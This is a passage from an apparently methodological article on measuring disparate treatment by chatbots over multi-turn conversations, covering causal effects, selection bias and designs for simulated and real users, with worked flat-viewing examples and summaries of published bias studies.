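The cue, such as a name, is an input to every reply, so it can affect the fifth reply even if the first four were the same in both arms. Both rules also take the history as input, so one changed reply can alter every message after it, a chain of changes called the cascade.

Conversations can diverge quickly. Suppose that after each exchange, the user has a 90% chance of writing the same next message in both arms. Over five exchanges, the chance that the messages match all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But two runs with the same name will diverge too, so a difference between two transcripts is no evidence that the name mattered. The tester needs an outcome that can be measured in every conversation, such as whether the user booked a flat viewing, and enough runs to compare how often users book one in each arm.

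### Three routes from a cue to later turns

Some later messages have to differ to keep the user's story consistent. Suppose Emily asks a letting agency's chatbot to draft an application for a flat, and it signs the draft "Emily Walsh". She replies, "Please add my email address, which starts with emily.walsh." In Greg's version, the tester has to change both the signature and the email address. Otherwise, the chatbot may react to the contradiction instead of the user's sex.

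The user's husband is harder to edit. If the tester changes him to a wife, both users are in opposite-sex couples. If he stays a husband, Greg is a man married to a man, and the arms differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about the same choice. The tester should make this choice before the test and apply it to every conversation, because these edits define the arms rather than result from anything the chatbot did.

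Other messages differ because the user is reacting to a different reply. Suppose Emily asks whether a flat is available, and the chatbot offers her a viewing on Tuesday at five. She writes, "Great, see you then." Lakisha asks the same question, but the chatbot tells her to fill in a form about her income, so she writes, "Is the flat still available?" A list of edits made in advance could not have produced that message, and "Great, see you then" would make no sense in Lakisha's chat.

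Finally, a change can spread through what the system stores or infers about the user. Suppose the chatbot asks Lakisha who else will live in the flat, and she mentions her two children. The chatbot saves "User has two children" in its memory. Emily also has two children, but the chatbot never asks her, so it saves nothing. A month later, both women open a new chat and ask for flats near the centre, and only Lakisha gets suggestions in the suburbs. To catch such effects, the tester has to preserve each user's memory between chats and keep the two users' memories separate.

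A model can also draw inferences from the conversation history without saving them to memory. *StabilityBench* (2026) turns single questions into conversation histories that differ in conversational style, language complexity and instructions about style. These cues are meant to stand in for features such as gender and social class, and may activate stereotypes in the model. A tester can read a memory entry, but can detect an unsaved inference only through its effect on later replies.

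### Earlier replies as both results and causes

Epidemiologists have studied the same structure in patients who receive treatment more than once. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) describes how Robins approached it, using an example in which HIV patients may receive drugs at two times. Shortly before the second, a doctor measures their CD4 count, a measure of immune health. The first treatment affects this count, which can influence the decision about the second treatment and also predicts survival.

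In a conversation, the cue is like the first treatment, the chatbot's first reply is like the CD4 count, and the user's next message is like the second treatment. Robins uses the term "dynamic regime" for a rule that chooses later treatments based on earlier results, such as treating everyone at first and continuing only with patients whose count is still low. A user policy such as "ask again if there is no offer" has the same form.

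Robins's g-formula gives the average outcome that would follow if everyone were under the same regime. For a conversation with a first reply r, a second message m and an outcome Y that is 1 for a booking and 0 otherwise, it becomes:

P(Y = 1 | c, π) = Σᵣ P(r | c) × Σₘ π(m | r) × P(Y = 1 | c, r, m)

The formula adds up the chances of a booking over every possible first reply and every message the user might send in response. The cue appears in the formula twice, because it affects which first reply the user gets and can affect how the chatbot responds to the second message.

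In a medical study, the formula gives the right answer only if the researchers recorded everything that influenced both the later treatment and the outcome. Doctors may have noticed something about a patient and not written it down. This is less of a problem in chatbot testing, because the tester chooses the user policy and the model's input contains all the information about the conversation that can affect its reply. The main exception is a product that adds notes or search results to the input that the tester cannot see.

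Early replies predict later ones. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes 270 conversations that a simulated user continued for three further exchanges. When a model's opening reply broke the requirement under test, its reply in each later exchange also broke it about 68% of the time. The opening reply may have caused the later violations, or the user's original request may have prompted all of them. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could replace the opening reply with an acceptable one and continue the conversation from there.

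### Total and direct effects

The total effect of a cue is the whole difference in the outcome when the cue changes and the rest of the conversation runs its course. With arms a and b and the same user policy in both:

Total effect = P(Y = 1 | a, π) − P(Y = 1 | b, π)

The direct effect is what remains when the earlier turns have the same text in both arms. If the tester sets the first reply to r:

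Direct effect at r = P(Y = 1 | a, r, π) − P(Y = 1 | b, r, π)

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this a controlled direct effect, because the researcher picks the value to hold fixed. He contrasts it with a natural direct effect, which holds the intermediate step at the value it would have had in one of the arms. His example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we give him no aspirin, as would be the case without the drug, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If we give him aspirin whether or not he takes the drug, the drug helps, so its controlled direct effect is not zero.

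Pearl explains that medical experiments can rarely measure the natural direct effect, because researchers would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Chatbot testers can do this easily by saving the first reply from Emily's conversation, putting it into Lakisha's conversation and continuing from there.

Pearl also argues that legal disputes about discrimination in hiring concern the direct effect. He cites a 1996 appeals court ruling in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same". An employer may be responsible for how it treats two equally qualified applicants, but not for how they got their qualifications. The argument doesn't fully apply to a conversation. Applicants get their qualifications outside the firm, but the chatbot produces the earlier replies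 itself, so a tester who holds those replies fixed leaves out some of the chatbot's conduct.

Giving every simulated user the same first reply can hide part of a cue's effect if the cue appears in the opening message. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same tasks to simulated users with different needs and habits. In five of its six domains, every user starts from the same question and the same saved reply. The chatbot never sees the user's description, and the opening question does not depend on it, so sharing the reply removes only random variation. If the opening question contained a name, sharing the reply would also remove the name's effect on that reply. In the sixth domain, mathematics, each simulated student writes an opening message in character and receives a separate reply, so the comparison includes any difference in the opening exchange.

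### A worked example with flat viewings

Suppose a letting agency's chatbot answers enquiries about a flat. It offers a viewing at once to 80% of users in arm A and 60% in arm B. An offer leads to a booking 90% of the time. Half of the users without an offer ask again, and asking again leads to a booking 80% of the time. Apart from the first reply, everything is the same in both arms. The g-formula gives:

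Arm A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80

Arm B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70

The gap in first offers is 20 points, but the gap in bookings is only 10, because some users who aren't offered a viewing at first get one by asking again. A first offer raises the chance of a booking by 50 points, from 40% to 90%, so a 20-point gap in first offers leads to a gap in bookings of 20% × 50, or 10 points.

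Now suppose that only 30% of arm B's users ask again. Their bookings fall to 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 63.6%, and the gap grows to 16.4 points. If the tester instead fixes the first reply to an offer in both arms, 90% of users book in each and the gap is zero. These figures answer different questions:

| Test | Bookings, arm A | Bookings, arm B | Gap in points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
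| Same user policy in both arms | 80% | 70% | 10 | Does the chatbot leave equally persistent users with fewer viewings? |
| Arm B's users ask again less often | 80% | 63.6% | 16.4 | How many fewer viewings does group B end up with, given how its members behave? |
| First reply fixed to an offer | 90% | 90% | 0 | Once both users have an offer, does the chatbot treat them differently? |

For a test of disparate treatment, the 10-point gap is the most useful of the three results. Both groups of users follow the same rule, so the gap must come from the chatbot. The zero correctly answers a narrow question but would be a misleading summary, because the test has removed the only reply in which this chatbot discriminates.

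The 16.4-point difference reflects both the chatbot's behaviour and the users'. The extra 6.4 points arise because fewer of arm B's users ask again. If they ask again less often even after an identical refusal, the figure is closer to a within-group effect, and the tester needs real data on how often each group asks again. But the chatbot may have written colder refusals to arm B, which would discourage anyone from asking again. In that case, unequal treatment caused the drop in persistence, and the drop belongs in the total effect. To find out, the tester can show both sets of refusals to the same people, without the names, and see how many would ask again.

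Even when both arms use the same user policy, the total effect depends on which policy the tester picks. If nobody asks again, the booking rates are 72% and 54%, a gap of 18 points. If everyone asks again, the same chatbot produces rates of 88% and 86%, a gap of 2 points. Very persistent simulated users therefore make this chatbot look almost fair, so it is better to report results for several levels of persistence.

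The choice of outcome matters too. When half of the users ask again, 20% of arm B's users have to write a second time to pursue a viewing, compared with 10% of arm A's. If the test counts only bookings, a viewing that took two attempts counts the same as one that took a single message.

The direct effect can also depend on which reply the tester fixes. Suppose asking again now works 80% of the time in arm A but only 60% in arm B, and the rest of the original example stays the same. If the tester fixes the first reply to a refusal, the booking rates are 40% in arm A and 30% in arm B, a gap of 10 points. Fixing the first reply to an offer still gives a gap of zero, so a tester who tried only the offer would miss the problem.

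### Audits that follow people through several decisions

Traditional audits have a similar limitation. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that they typically examine a single episode, such as one job search or credit application, and so miss discrimination that accumulates. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) designed an "iterated audit" to measure some of it.

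In their first experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms. Among applicants with no work experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. For applicants with one previous job, the gap was only 4 points. But having a previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points overall, and Black applicants would have had a harder time getting that first job. The researchers combined these results with data on local vacancies and on how often callbacks lead to employment. They estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring came from discrimination in the first, and a standard audit of the second round would have missed that half.

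Their second experiment offers a template for chatbot tests because its intermediate step was a piece of text. They had a language model write recommendation letters for fictitious applicants with male or female names, then gave hiring managers three sets of applications: male names with the letters written for men, female names with those same letters, and female names with the letters written for women. Applicants in the first set received wage ratings 21% higher than those in the last. When the letters were the same, the gaps in wages and hiring shrank and were no longer statistically significant, so nearly all the discrimination came through the letters.

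A chatbot tester can build the same three sets from saved conversations:

| Set | Name the chatbot sees | Earlier turns come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emily | Emily's conversations |
| 2 | Lakisha | Emily's conversations, edited for consistency |
| 3 | Lakisha | Lakisha's conversations |

Comparing sets 1 and 2 gives the natural direct effect on what follows. Comparing sets 2 and 3 gives the effect that passes through the earlier turns, and comparing sets 1 and 3 gives the total effect. In the original version of the viewing example, the first comparison would show no gap, and the other two would each show a gap of 10 points.

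The split can change depending on which arm the tester starts from. In the version where asking again works less well in arm B, the total effect is 14 points regardless of the starting arm. But the direct effect is 2 points if both arms receive arm A's first replies, because few users have to ask again, and 4 points if both receive arm B's. Both figures are valid, so the tester should say which first replies the test used.

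### Comparing only conversations with the same first answer

Trying to avoid the cascade by comparing only conversations that began alike can introduce a new bias. For example, a tester might let both arms run freely, keep only the conversations in which the chatbot initially refused, and check whether it treated the two groups equally after that.

Robins and Wasserman (2013), in *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs*, use a trial of the AIDS drug AZT to illustrate the problem. Both AZT and a weak immune system can cause anaemia, and a weak immune system also raises the amount of virus in the blood. Suppose AZT has no effect on the virus. Among patients with anaemia, those on a low dose are more likely to have a weak immune system, because the drug is a less likely explanation for their anaemia. They will therefore tend to have more virus,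 and AZT will seem to reduce it. In a large enough trial, comparing patients with the same anaemia status is almost certain to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

Research on policing has the same difficulty, since police records cover only people officers stopped. If officers stop White civilians only for serious behaviour but stop minority civilians for minor behaviour too, the minority civilians in the records will be less threatening on average. Equal use of force against the two groups would then hide discrimination. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reanalysed data from New York. They estimated that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory when they ignored bias in stops, and 39% when they corrected for it. The corrected estimate relies on assumptions that are hard to verify.

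The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a tester sends 100 enquiries about flats in each arm. Twenty are vague, and the chatbot refuses them in both arms. Another 20 are complete, and the chatbot refuses them only in arm B. When users ask again, vague enquiries succeed 60% of the time and complete ones succeed 90% of the time, regardless of the name used.

| Enquiries refused at first | Arm A | Arm B |
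|---|---|---|
| Vague | 20 | 20 |
| Complete | 0 | 20 |
| Success after asking again | 60% | 75% |

The chatbot treats the arms equally after a refusal and treats arm B worse before it. Yet if the tester looks only at refused enquiries, the chatbot seems to favour arm B by 15 points. The tester can remove this bias by comparing only the 20 vague enquiries that the chatbot refused in both arms, which gives 60% in each. But that comparison leaves out the 20 complete enquiries, where all the discrimination took place.

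*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) treats selection as a less serious obstacle. It considers a prosecutor who reads reports on people the police have already arrested. Even if the arrests were biased, we can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently had the report stated a different race. Researchers can estimate this from records if, among arrested people with the same recorded features, the stated race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either stated race. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability and think it may hold approximately in some settings.

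Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, reply that it would usually require separate biases to cancel exactly. In their view, it amounts to assuming that race is forgotten after the stop and then reassigned at random. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* adds that an effect among people the police have already detained can differ considerably from more familiar causal effects.

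Chatbot testers can stop a conversation after the first reply, randomly reassign the name, edit the history to match and let the conversation continue. Knox and colleagues consider the equivalent unrealistic for police records. Because the new assignment is independent of how the conversation reached that point, the comparison doesn't require assuming that biases cancel out. It shows whether the name affects the next reply for users with that history, but not whether the name affected who ended up with that history.

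### Spoken requests that began with the same refusal

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which every speaker started with a refusal. GPT-4o wrote short requests, such as one from a job applicant describing their background and asking whether they were suitable. Software then read each request aloud in voices that differed in apparent age, sex or accent. The spoken dialogue models made yes-or-no decisions about job interviews, awards and task assignments.

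For the conversations with several turns, Wu and colleagues selected requests that had initially received identical negative answers. Over four further turns, they contradicted the refusal and pressed for the alternative. They then measured how often the model changed its decision and how many rounds this took on average:

| Speaker | Qwen2.5-Omni, decisions changed | Qwen2.5-Omni, rounds | GLM-4-Voice, decisions changed | GLM-4-Voice, rounds |
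|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger man | 71% | 2.66 | 91% | 2.29 |
| Younger woman | 69% | 2.63 | 84% | 2.37 |
| Older man | 88% | 2.73 | 95% | 2.25 |

Older men were the most successful with both models, and younger women the least. Qwen2.5-Omni changed its decision for older men 17 points more often than for younger men. Testing only the first answer would have found no difference on these requests, since every speaker received a refusal. The results don't include the number of requests or any confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of each gap could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether age has the same effect for both sexes, because the results leave out older women.

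Wu and colleagues seem to have kept a request only if the model refused it for every group, since they describe the first answers as identical and showing no apparent bias. If so, all the groups have the same requests, and differences between requests can't explain the gaps. If they had instead kept every request that the model refused for a given voice, the groups could have ended up with different requests, like the vague and complete enquiries above, and the selection could have biased the comparison.

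The researchers also turned off random sampling. A recording should then get the same answer each time, which let them identify the requests that a model refused for every voice.

The result still applies only to those requests. On the first answer alone, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average unfairness score of 0.198 for age. If each answer counts as yes or no, the older and younger voices received different decisions on about a fifth of the requests. The test with several turns excludes all of these, so it could not detect whether older speakers do better after a refusal but are refused more often to begin with.

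The refusals may also have differed in ways that a yes-or-no label doesn't capture. "No, you lack experience" and "Not yet, but you're close" are both refusals, but the second is easier to argue with. If the wording varied with the speaker's voice, part of the gap could come from the first reply rather than from how the model responded to pressure. Giving every speaker the same saved refusal would rule this out.

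The average number of rounds may also have a selection problem. If it covers only successful attempts, older men's average includes difficult requests on which the other speakers failed. This could explain why Qwen2.5-Omni's average was higher for older men, which Wu and colleagues interpret as showing that older men needed more interactions to change a decision. Counting each failure as five rounds would give averages of about 3.0 for older men, 3.3 for younger men and 3.4 for younger women, reversing the order.

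A fuller test would apply the same pressure after every initial refusal, even when only some speakers were refused, and compare the final decisions on all requests. This would measure the total effect of the speaker's voice. Comparing the final decisions on just the requests initially refused for everyone would then show how much of that effect arises after the first answer.

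## Building the user's side of the conversation

The gap a multi-turn test finds depends on the user policy. In the flat-viewing example, the gap was 18 points if nobody asked again and 2 points if everybody did. The tester must choose a policy unless the AI only reads finished conversations, such as call transcripts. The tester can write all the user's messages in advance, write rules for choosing them, have a language model write them, or recruit people to write them.

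| Design | What decides the next message | Effect it estimates | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replay | A list written in advance | Total effect for a user who ignores the replies, or a direct effect if the tester fixes the earlier replies too | Every word the user writes | Messages stop fitting the replies |
| Branching script | Written rules that depend on the reply | Total effect for a user who follows the rules | The user's response to each kind of reply | Some replies fit none of the rules |
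| Simulated user | A language model | Total effect for users who behave like the model | The instructions, but not the wording | The model behaves unlike people, or plays each group differently |
| Recruited people | A person | Total effect for those people if the tester assigns the cue at random, otherwise a gap between groups | The task | People differ in many ways, and they cost far more |

### Fixed replay

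In a fixed replay, the tester sends the same list of messages in both arms, whatever the chatbot replies. Only the cue differs, so a gap can't come from one user being ruder or more persistent than the other. The test is also easy to repeat.

Even when the user's messages are fixed, the conversations can diverge, because the chatbot's replies may differ between Emily and Lakisha and each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. The result is therefore a total effect, but for an unusual user who never reacts to the chatbot's replies.

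A script fails when a message doesn't fit the chatbot's previous reply. Suppose the second message is "The first time you offered works for me", and the chatbot has offered viewings to 80% of users in arm A and 60% in arm B. The message makes no sense in 20% of arm A's conversations and 40% of arm B's. If the chatbot responds poorly to confusing messages, the script itself will widen the gap between the arms. A message that fits any reply, such as "What should I do next?", avoids this problem but reveals little about how the chatbot negotiates.

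*FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,195 conversations, each with five preset user messages built from existing collections of stereotypes and toxic statements. GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's final reply was biased. The conversations apply six kinds of pressure. In one, the user asks the chatbot to paraphrase biased claims and later asks a question that invites it to repeat them. In another, the user keeps insisting that a request contains no bias, which makes sense only if the chatbot has refused it.

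On stereotypes, ChatGPT's final reply was biased in 37% of the conversations that planted biased claims, but in only 2% of those that spread the biased idea across separate questions. Fan and colleagues conclude that bias accumulates over the turns. But several of their scripts start with harmless requests and end with the biased question, so some of the increase may come from the order of the questions.

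### Preset and responsive messages compared

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) replaced the preset messages with ones that respond to the chatbot. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a stereotype such as "women are emotional" and had it write an opening question on the topic. After each of the chatbot's replies, GPT-4o mini read the conversation and wrote a follow-up. The researchers told it not to use slurs or explicit negative stereotypes, and the chatbot never saw the original sentence. They used 240 stereotypes to test six models, including Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

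They also ran five of the six *FairMT-Bench* tasks on the same models. GPT-4o mini rated each conversation's coherence from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.59 to 4.97 across models with responsive messages, and from 3.03 to 3.50 with preset ones. Llama 3.1 8B's conversations scored only about 2.4 when the user kept insisting that there was no bias.

GPT-4o mini also wrote the responsive messages, so it was partly rating its own output. But three of the researchers separately checked 125 turns and judged 99% of the user's messages coherent with what came before.

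Responsive messages drew out less bias. Llama gave a biased reply within five turns in 19% of conversations with responsive messages, compared with 49% with preset ones. The models also ranked differently, with Olmo 3 7B doing relatively badly with preset messages but relatively well with responsive ones. Hida and colleagues note that the two tests differ in other ways, including how hard they push for a biased answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of responding to the chatbot.

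When the conversations were then extended to ten turns, the first biased reply came between turns 6 and 10 in 7.92% to 11.25% of them, depending on the model. In 4.58% to 10% of conversations, bias returned after at least one unbiased reply. A five-turn test would have missed the late cases, and a test that scored only the last reply could have missed bias that appeared earlier and then stopped.

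Bias can first appear late in a conversation even if the chatbot isn't becoming more biased as it talks. If every reply had an independent 3% chance of being biased, 14% of conversations would contain a biased reply by turn 5 and 26% by turn 10. The share of biased replies at each turn showed no consistent rise in these experiments, which fits this explanation. The researchers ran the whole procedure only once, so they don't claim that a second run would give the same figures.

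*DyMT-ESB* varies the stereotype's topic, not the user's identity. It can show that a chatbot endorses a stereotype about women, but not that it treats women worse when they ask for help. A tester could adapt it by running each topic under two names and giving the name only to the chatbot.

### A varied history with an identical last question

*StabilityBench* varies the conversation history but keeps the ending fixed. Its software chooses the user's first language from a list of 18, their level of education (high or low), their style (assertive or hesitant) and, in some cases, whether they have health insurance. The opening message mentions the language and insurance, while education and style affect the wording. The conversation ends with a question copied exactly from an existing benchmark.

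Because the last question is identical, any difference in the final answer must come from the history or from chance. The history includes the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so the design measures their combined effect on the final answer.

In the worst cases, the added history turned more than 17% of originally correct answers to medical questions into incorrect ones. On a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the range was 2.5% to 12.5%. These figures come from comparing answers to a question asked after a conversation with answers to the same question asked alone, so they mix the effect of the user's background with the effect of having any earlier conversation. *StabilityBench* acknowledges that it cannot separate the two. The figures also count only answers that went from right to wrong, so random variation alone would produce some of these changes.

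To test for disparate treatment, the tester should compare two histories, for example one in which the user's first language is German and one in which it is Korean. The rest of the user's messages should be the same.

### A script with branching rules

Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, tested for discrimination in an exchange where each side responds to the other. They sent 38 testers to 153 randomly selected car dealerships around Chicago. Two testers bargained for the same model of car at each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, for a total of 306 negotiations. One tester in each pair was always a White man.

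The testers followed these rules:

1. Choose a car quickly and say that you can arrange your own financing.
2. Wait for the dealer to name a price, and ask for one if five minutes pass without an offer.
3. Wait another five minutes, then offer what the car cost the dealer, as estimated from published price guides.
4. If the dealer lowers the price, make a higher offer according to a formula.
5. Stop when the dealer tries to accept your offer or refuses to go on.

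There were two formulas. At some dealerships, testers split the difference between their own last offer and the dealer's. At others, they ignored the size of the dealer's concession and raised their offer by 20% of the distance to the sticker price:

Next offer = last offer + 0.2 × (sticker price − last offer)

Suppose the sticker price is $14,000 and the tester starts at $11,000. With the 20% formula, every tester's next offers are $11,600 and $12,080, as in a fixed replay, and the dealer decides only whether the bargaining continues. If testers split the difference instead, a dealer who asks one tester for $13,000 gets a counteroffer of $12,000, while a dealer who asks another for $13,600 gets $12,300. The second tester offers $300 more, half of the dealer's extra $600, although both testers followed the same rule. Testers did slightly better by splitting the difference, but not significantly.

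The testers were all 28 to 32 years old and had three or four years of higher education. They wore similar clothes and drove similar rented cars. They spent two days memorising the script and practising, and had prepared answers to likely questions, such as where they worked. They did not know that the study was about discrimination or that someone else would visit the same dealership.

| Testers | Dealer's average profit on first offer | Dealer's average profit on final offer | Reduction |
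|---|---|---|---|
| 18 White men | $1,019 | $564 | 45% |
| 7 White women | $1,127 | $657 | 42% |
| 8 Black women | $1,337 | $975 | 27% |
| 5 Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | 15% |

Final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to White men, and final offers to Black women were about $410 higher. The $92 gap for White women was not statistically significant. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer to the White man was lower than the price the other tester reached after an average of 45 minutes of bargaining.

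Ayres and Siegelman consider the first offer the better-controlled outcome, because the tester had done little to influence it. The final offer is closer to what a customer would pay. When they compared testers at the same dealership, the gap for Black women grew from $281 to $405 over the negotiation. For Black men it stayed at about $1,061, so nearly all of their disadvantage was already in the first offer. A chatbot tester should likewise report the gap both after the first reply and at the end of the conversation.

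The stopping rule affected the results too. Dealers tried to accept an offer in 25.6% of negotiations with White men and 14.9% of the others. A dealer who accepts might have gone lower, so the final prices probably understate the advantage White men could have gotten. A chatbot test has the same limitation if the user ends the conversation at the first acceptable answer.

The script could not make the testers identical. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) points out that in such studies it is hard to rule out that the real cause is behaviour or demeanour that happens to vary with race. All the results for Black men came from five testers. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) reports that in an initial test, published in 1991, dealers asked Black women for the highest markups, more than three times those for White men. In the larger study, Black men received the worst offers. Differences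 between a few individual testers may have contributed to the change.

A chatbot test avoids this problem because the messages contain everything the chatbot learns about the user. For the letting agency, the rules might be:

| If the chatbot | The user writes |
|---|---|
| Offers a viewing | "Thanks, I'll take the earliest time." |
| Asks about income | "I earn $70,000 a year." |
| Gives no clear answer | "Is the flat still available?" (no more than twice) |
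| Says the flat is gone | "Could you tell me if it becomes free again?" |

This measures the total effect for a user who follows these rules. A person or program has to match each reply to a row, and should do so without access to the user's name. Otherwise a vague reply might count as an offer in one arm and not in the other.

Some replies will fit none of the rows. If these conversations are more common for Lakisha and the tester discards them, the remaining conversations are no longer comparable. It is better to answer such replies with a default message and report how often each arm needed it.

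### Simulated users

A simulated user can respond to replies that nobody anticipated. The tester gives a language model a goal, such as booking a viewing, along with the conversation so far, and asks it to write the user's next message. Both arms use the same model and instructions, but the tester doesn't control the exact wording of the user's messages.

The result can depend heavily on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent looks up and changes records in a shop's database. GPT-4o was the agent in every run, and it completed 67.0% of 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Some of the difference may be because Sonnet 4.5 had seen the benchmark in its training data.

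Simulated users also differ from people in consistent ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators do 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators often gave all the relevant details at once, and many politely tried another approach where a person would have complained.

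This cooperativeness can hide disparate treatment. Suppose a chatbot tends to ask Lakisha for proof of income but not Emily. If both simulated users volunteer their income in the first message, the chatbot has no reason to ask either of them. Patience can also hide a gap, as in the flat-viewing example. Finding no gap with very cooperative users is therefore weak evidence that there is none with impatient users.

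A more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic user. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index where people who did the same tasks scored 92.7 against one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, general ability did not reliably predict the score. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5 mini's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They note that this was a small first attempt.

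### Recruited people and gaps between real groups

People can supply the impatience and vagueness that simulators lack. The tester gives each participant a task, such as getting advice on a job offer, and lets them write in their own words. The way the tester introduces the attribute affects what the results mean.

The software can randomly add "User name is Emily" or "User name is Lakisha" to the chatbot's memory without showing the name to the participant. Random assignment separates the name from the participant's own race, style and persistence. With enough participants, the difference in average outcomes is the total effect of the name for people like them. The design fails if the chatbot greets a participant by the wrong name, so the software has to hide names in the replies.

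The tester can instead recruit members of different groups and compare their results. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (also called African American English). The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people.

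The overall difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But it isn't evidence of disparate treatment by itself, because the two groups sent the agent different messages. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user, 24.5% to the agent and 11.1% to both. If a customer asks to exchange the wrong item, even a fair agent will fail the task. The figures don't show how much of the 11-point gap came from user error. "User error" can also be a misleading label if the agent caused the confusion by misreading a dialect or asking an unclear question.

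The study also recruited people who differed in both race and dialect, so it can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers had removed names from the tasks, so the main differences the agent could respond to were how people wrote and what they asked for. The figures don't show whether the agent misunderstood the dialect or made less effort for people who used it.

The measure of success is another weakness. τ-bench checks whether the shop's database ends up exactly as expected. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. A gap in the automatic score may therefore differ from the gap in how well the agent served people.

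To isolate the effect of dialect, a tester could pair a real message in African American English with a checked standard English version, give the agent each version after the same conversation history, and compare its next replies.

### Calibration for different groups

Seshadri and colleagues also measured how well simulated customers predicted the agent's success with real ones. They sorted the 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, then calculated:

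Calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with simulated users at level i|

Here wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at level i. Averages can hide errors. If the agent succeeds on 30% of hard tasks and 70% of easy ones with people, and on 10% and 90% with simulated users, the overall success rate is 50% for both, but the calibration error is 20 points.

The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English, so simulated customers predicted less accurately how well the agent would serve the second group. But this finding partly repeats the gap in success, because the simulated customers succeeded half the time on average, and a group that succeeds 39.4% of the time must therefore have an error of at least about 10 points.

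Some of the error for both groups may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, and some tasks may have failed all five times by chance. That would make the simulations understate success on the hardest tasks, as they did. It wouldn't explain why the error was larger for one group, since both groups drew on the same tasks.

### When the simulator knows the user's group

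Testers often describe the user to the simulator. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which contains the user's goal and demographics, the conversation so far, and a request for the next message. This may be reasonable for generating varied users, but in a test for disparate treatment it lets the simulator's own assumptions about a group affect the result.

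Suppose a letting agency's chatbot ignores names completely. It offers a viewing at once to 70% of users, and 90% of them book. Asking again leads to a booking 80% of the time. When the tester tells the simulator that the user is Emily, it asks again in half of the conversations without an offer. When the tester tells it that the user is Lakisha, it writes a more hesitant character who asks again in only 30% of them. The booking rates are:

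Emily: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 75.0%

Lakisha: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 70.2%

The tester would report a gap of 4.8 points for a chatbot that treats everyone alike. A simulator that plays Lakisha as unusually persistent could instead hide real discrimination.

The tester can separate the two sources by varying what the chatbot sees and what the simulator knows independently:

| | Simulator told "Emily" | Simulator told "Lakisha" |
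|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sees "Emily" | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| Chatbot sees "Lakisha" | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Moving down a column changes only the chatbot's information and shows no effect. Moving across a row changes only the simulator's information and shows the whole 4.8 points. The usual test compares the top left with the bottom right and mixes the two. In symbols, let a and b be the names that the chatbot sees, and let π₁ and π₂ be the simulator's behaviour when it has the first or second name:

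P(Y = 1 | a, π₁) − P(Y = 1 | b, π₂) = [P(Y = 1 | a, π₁) − P(Y = 1 | b, π₁)] + [P(Y = 1 | b, π₁) − P(Y = 1 | b, π₂)]

The first bracket is the chatbot's contribution and the second is the simulator's.

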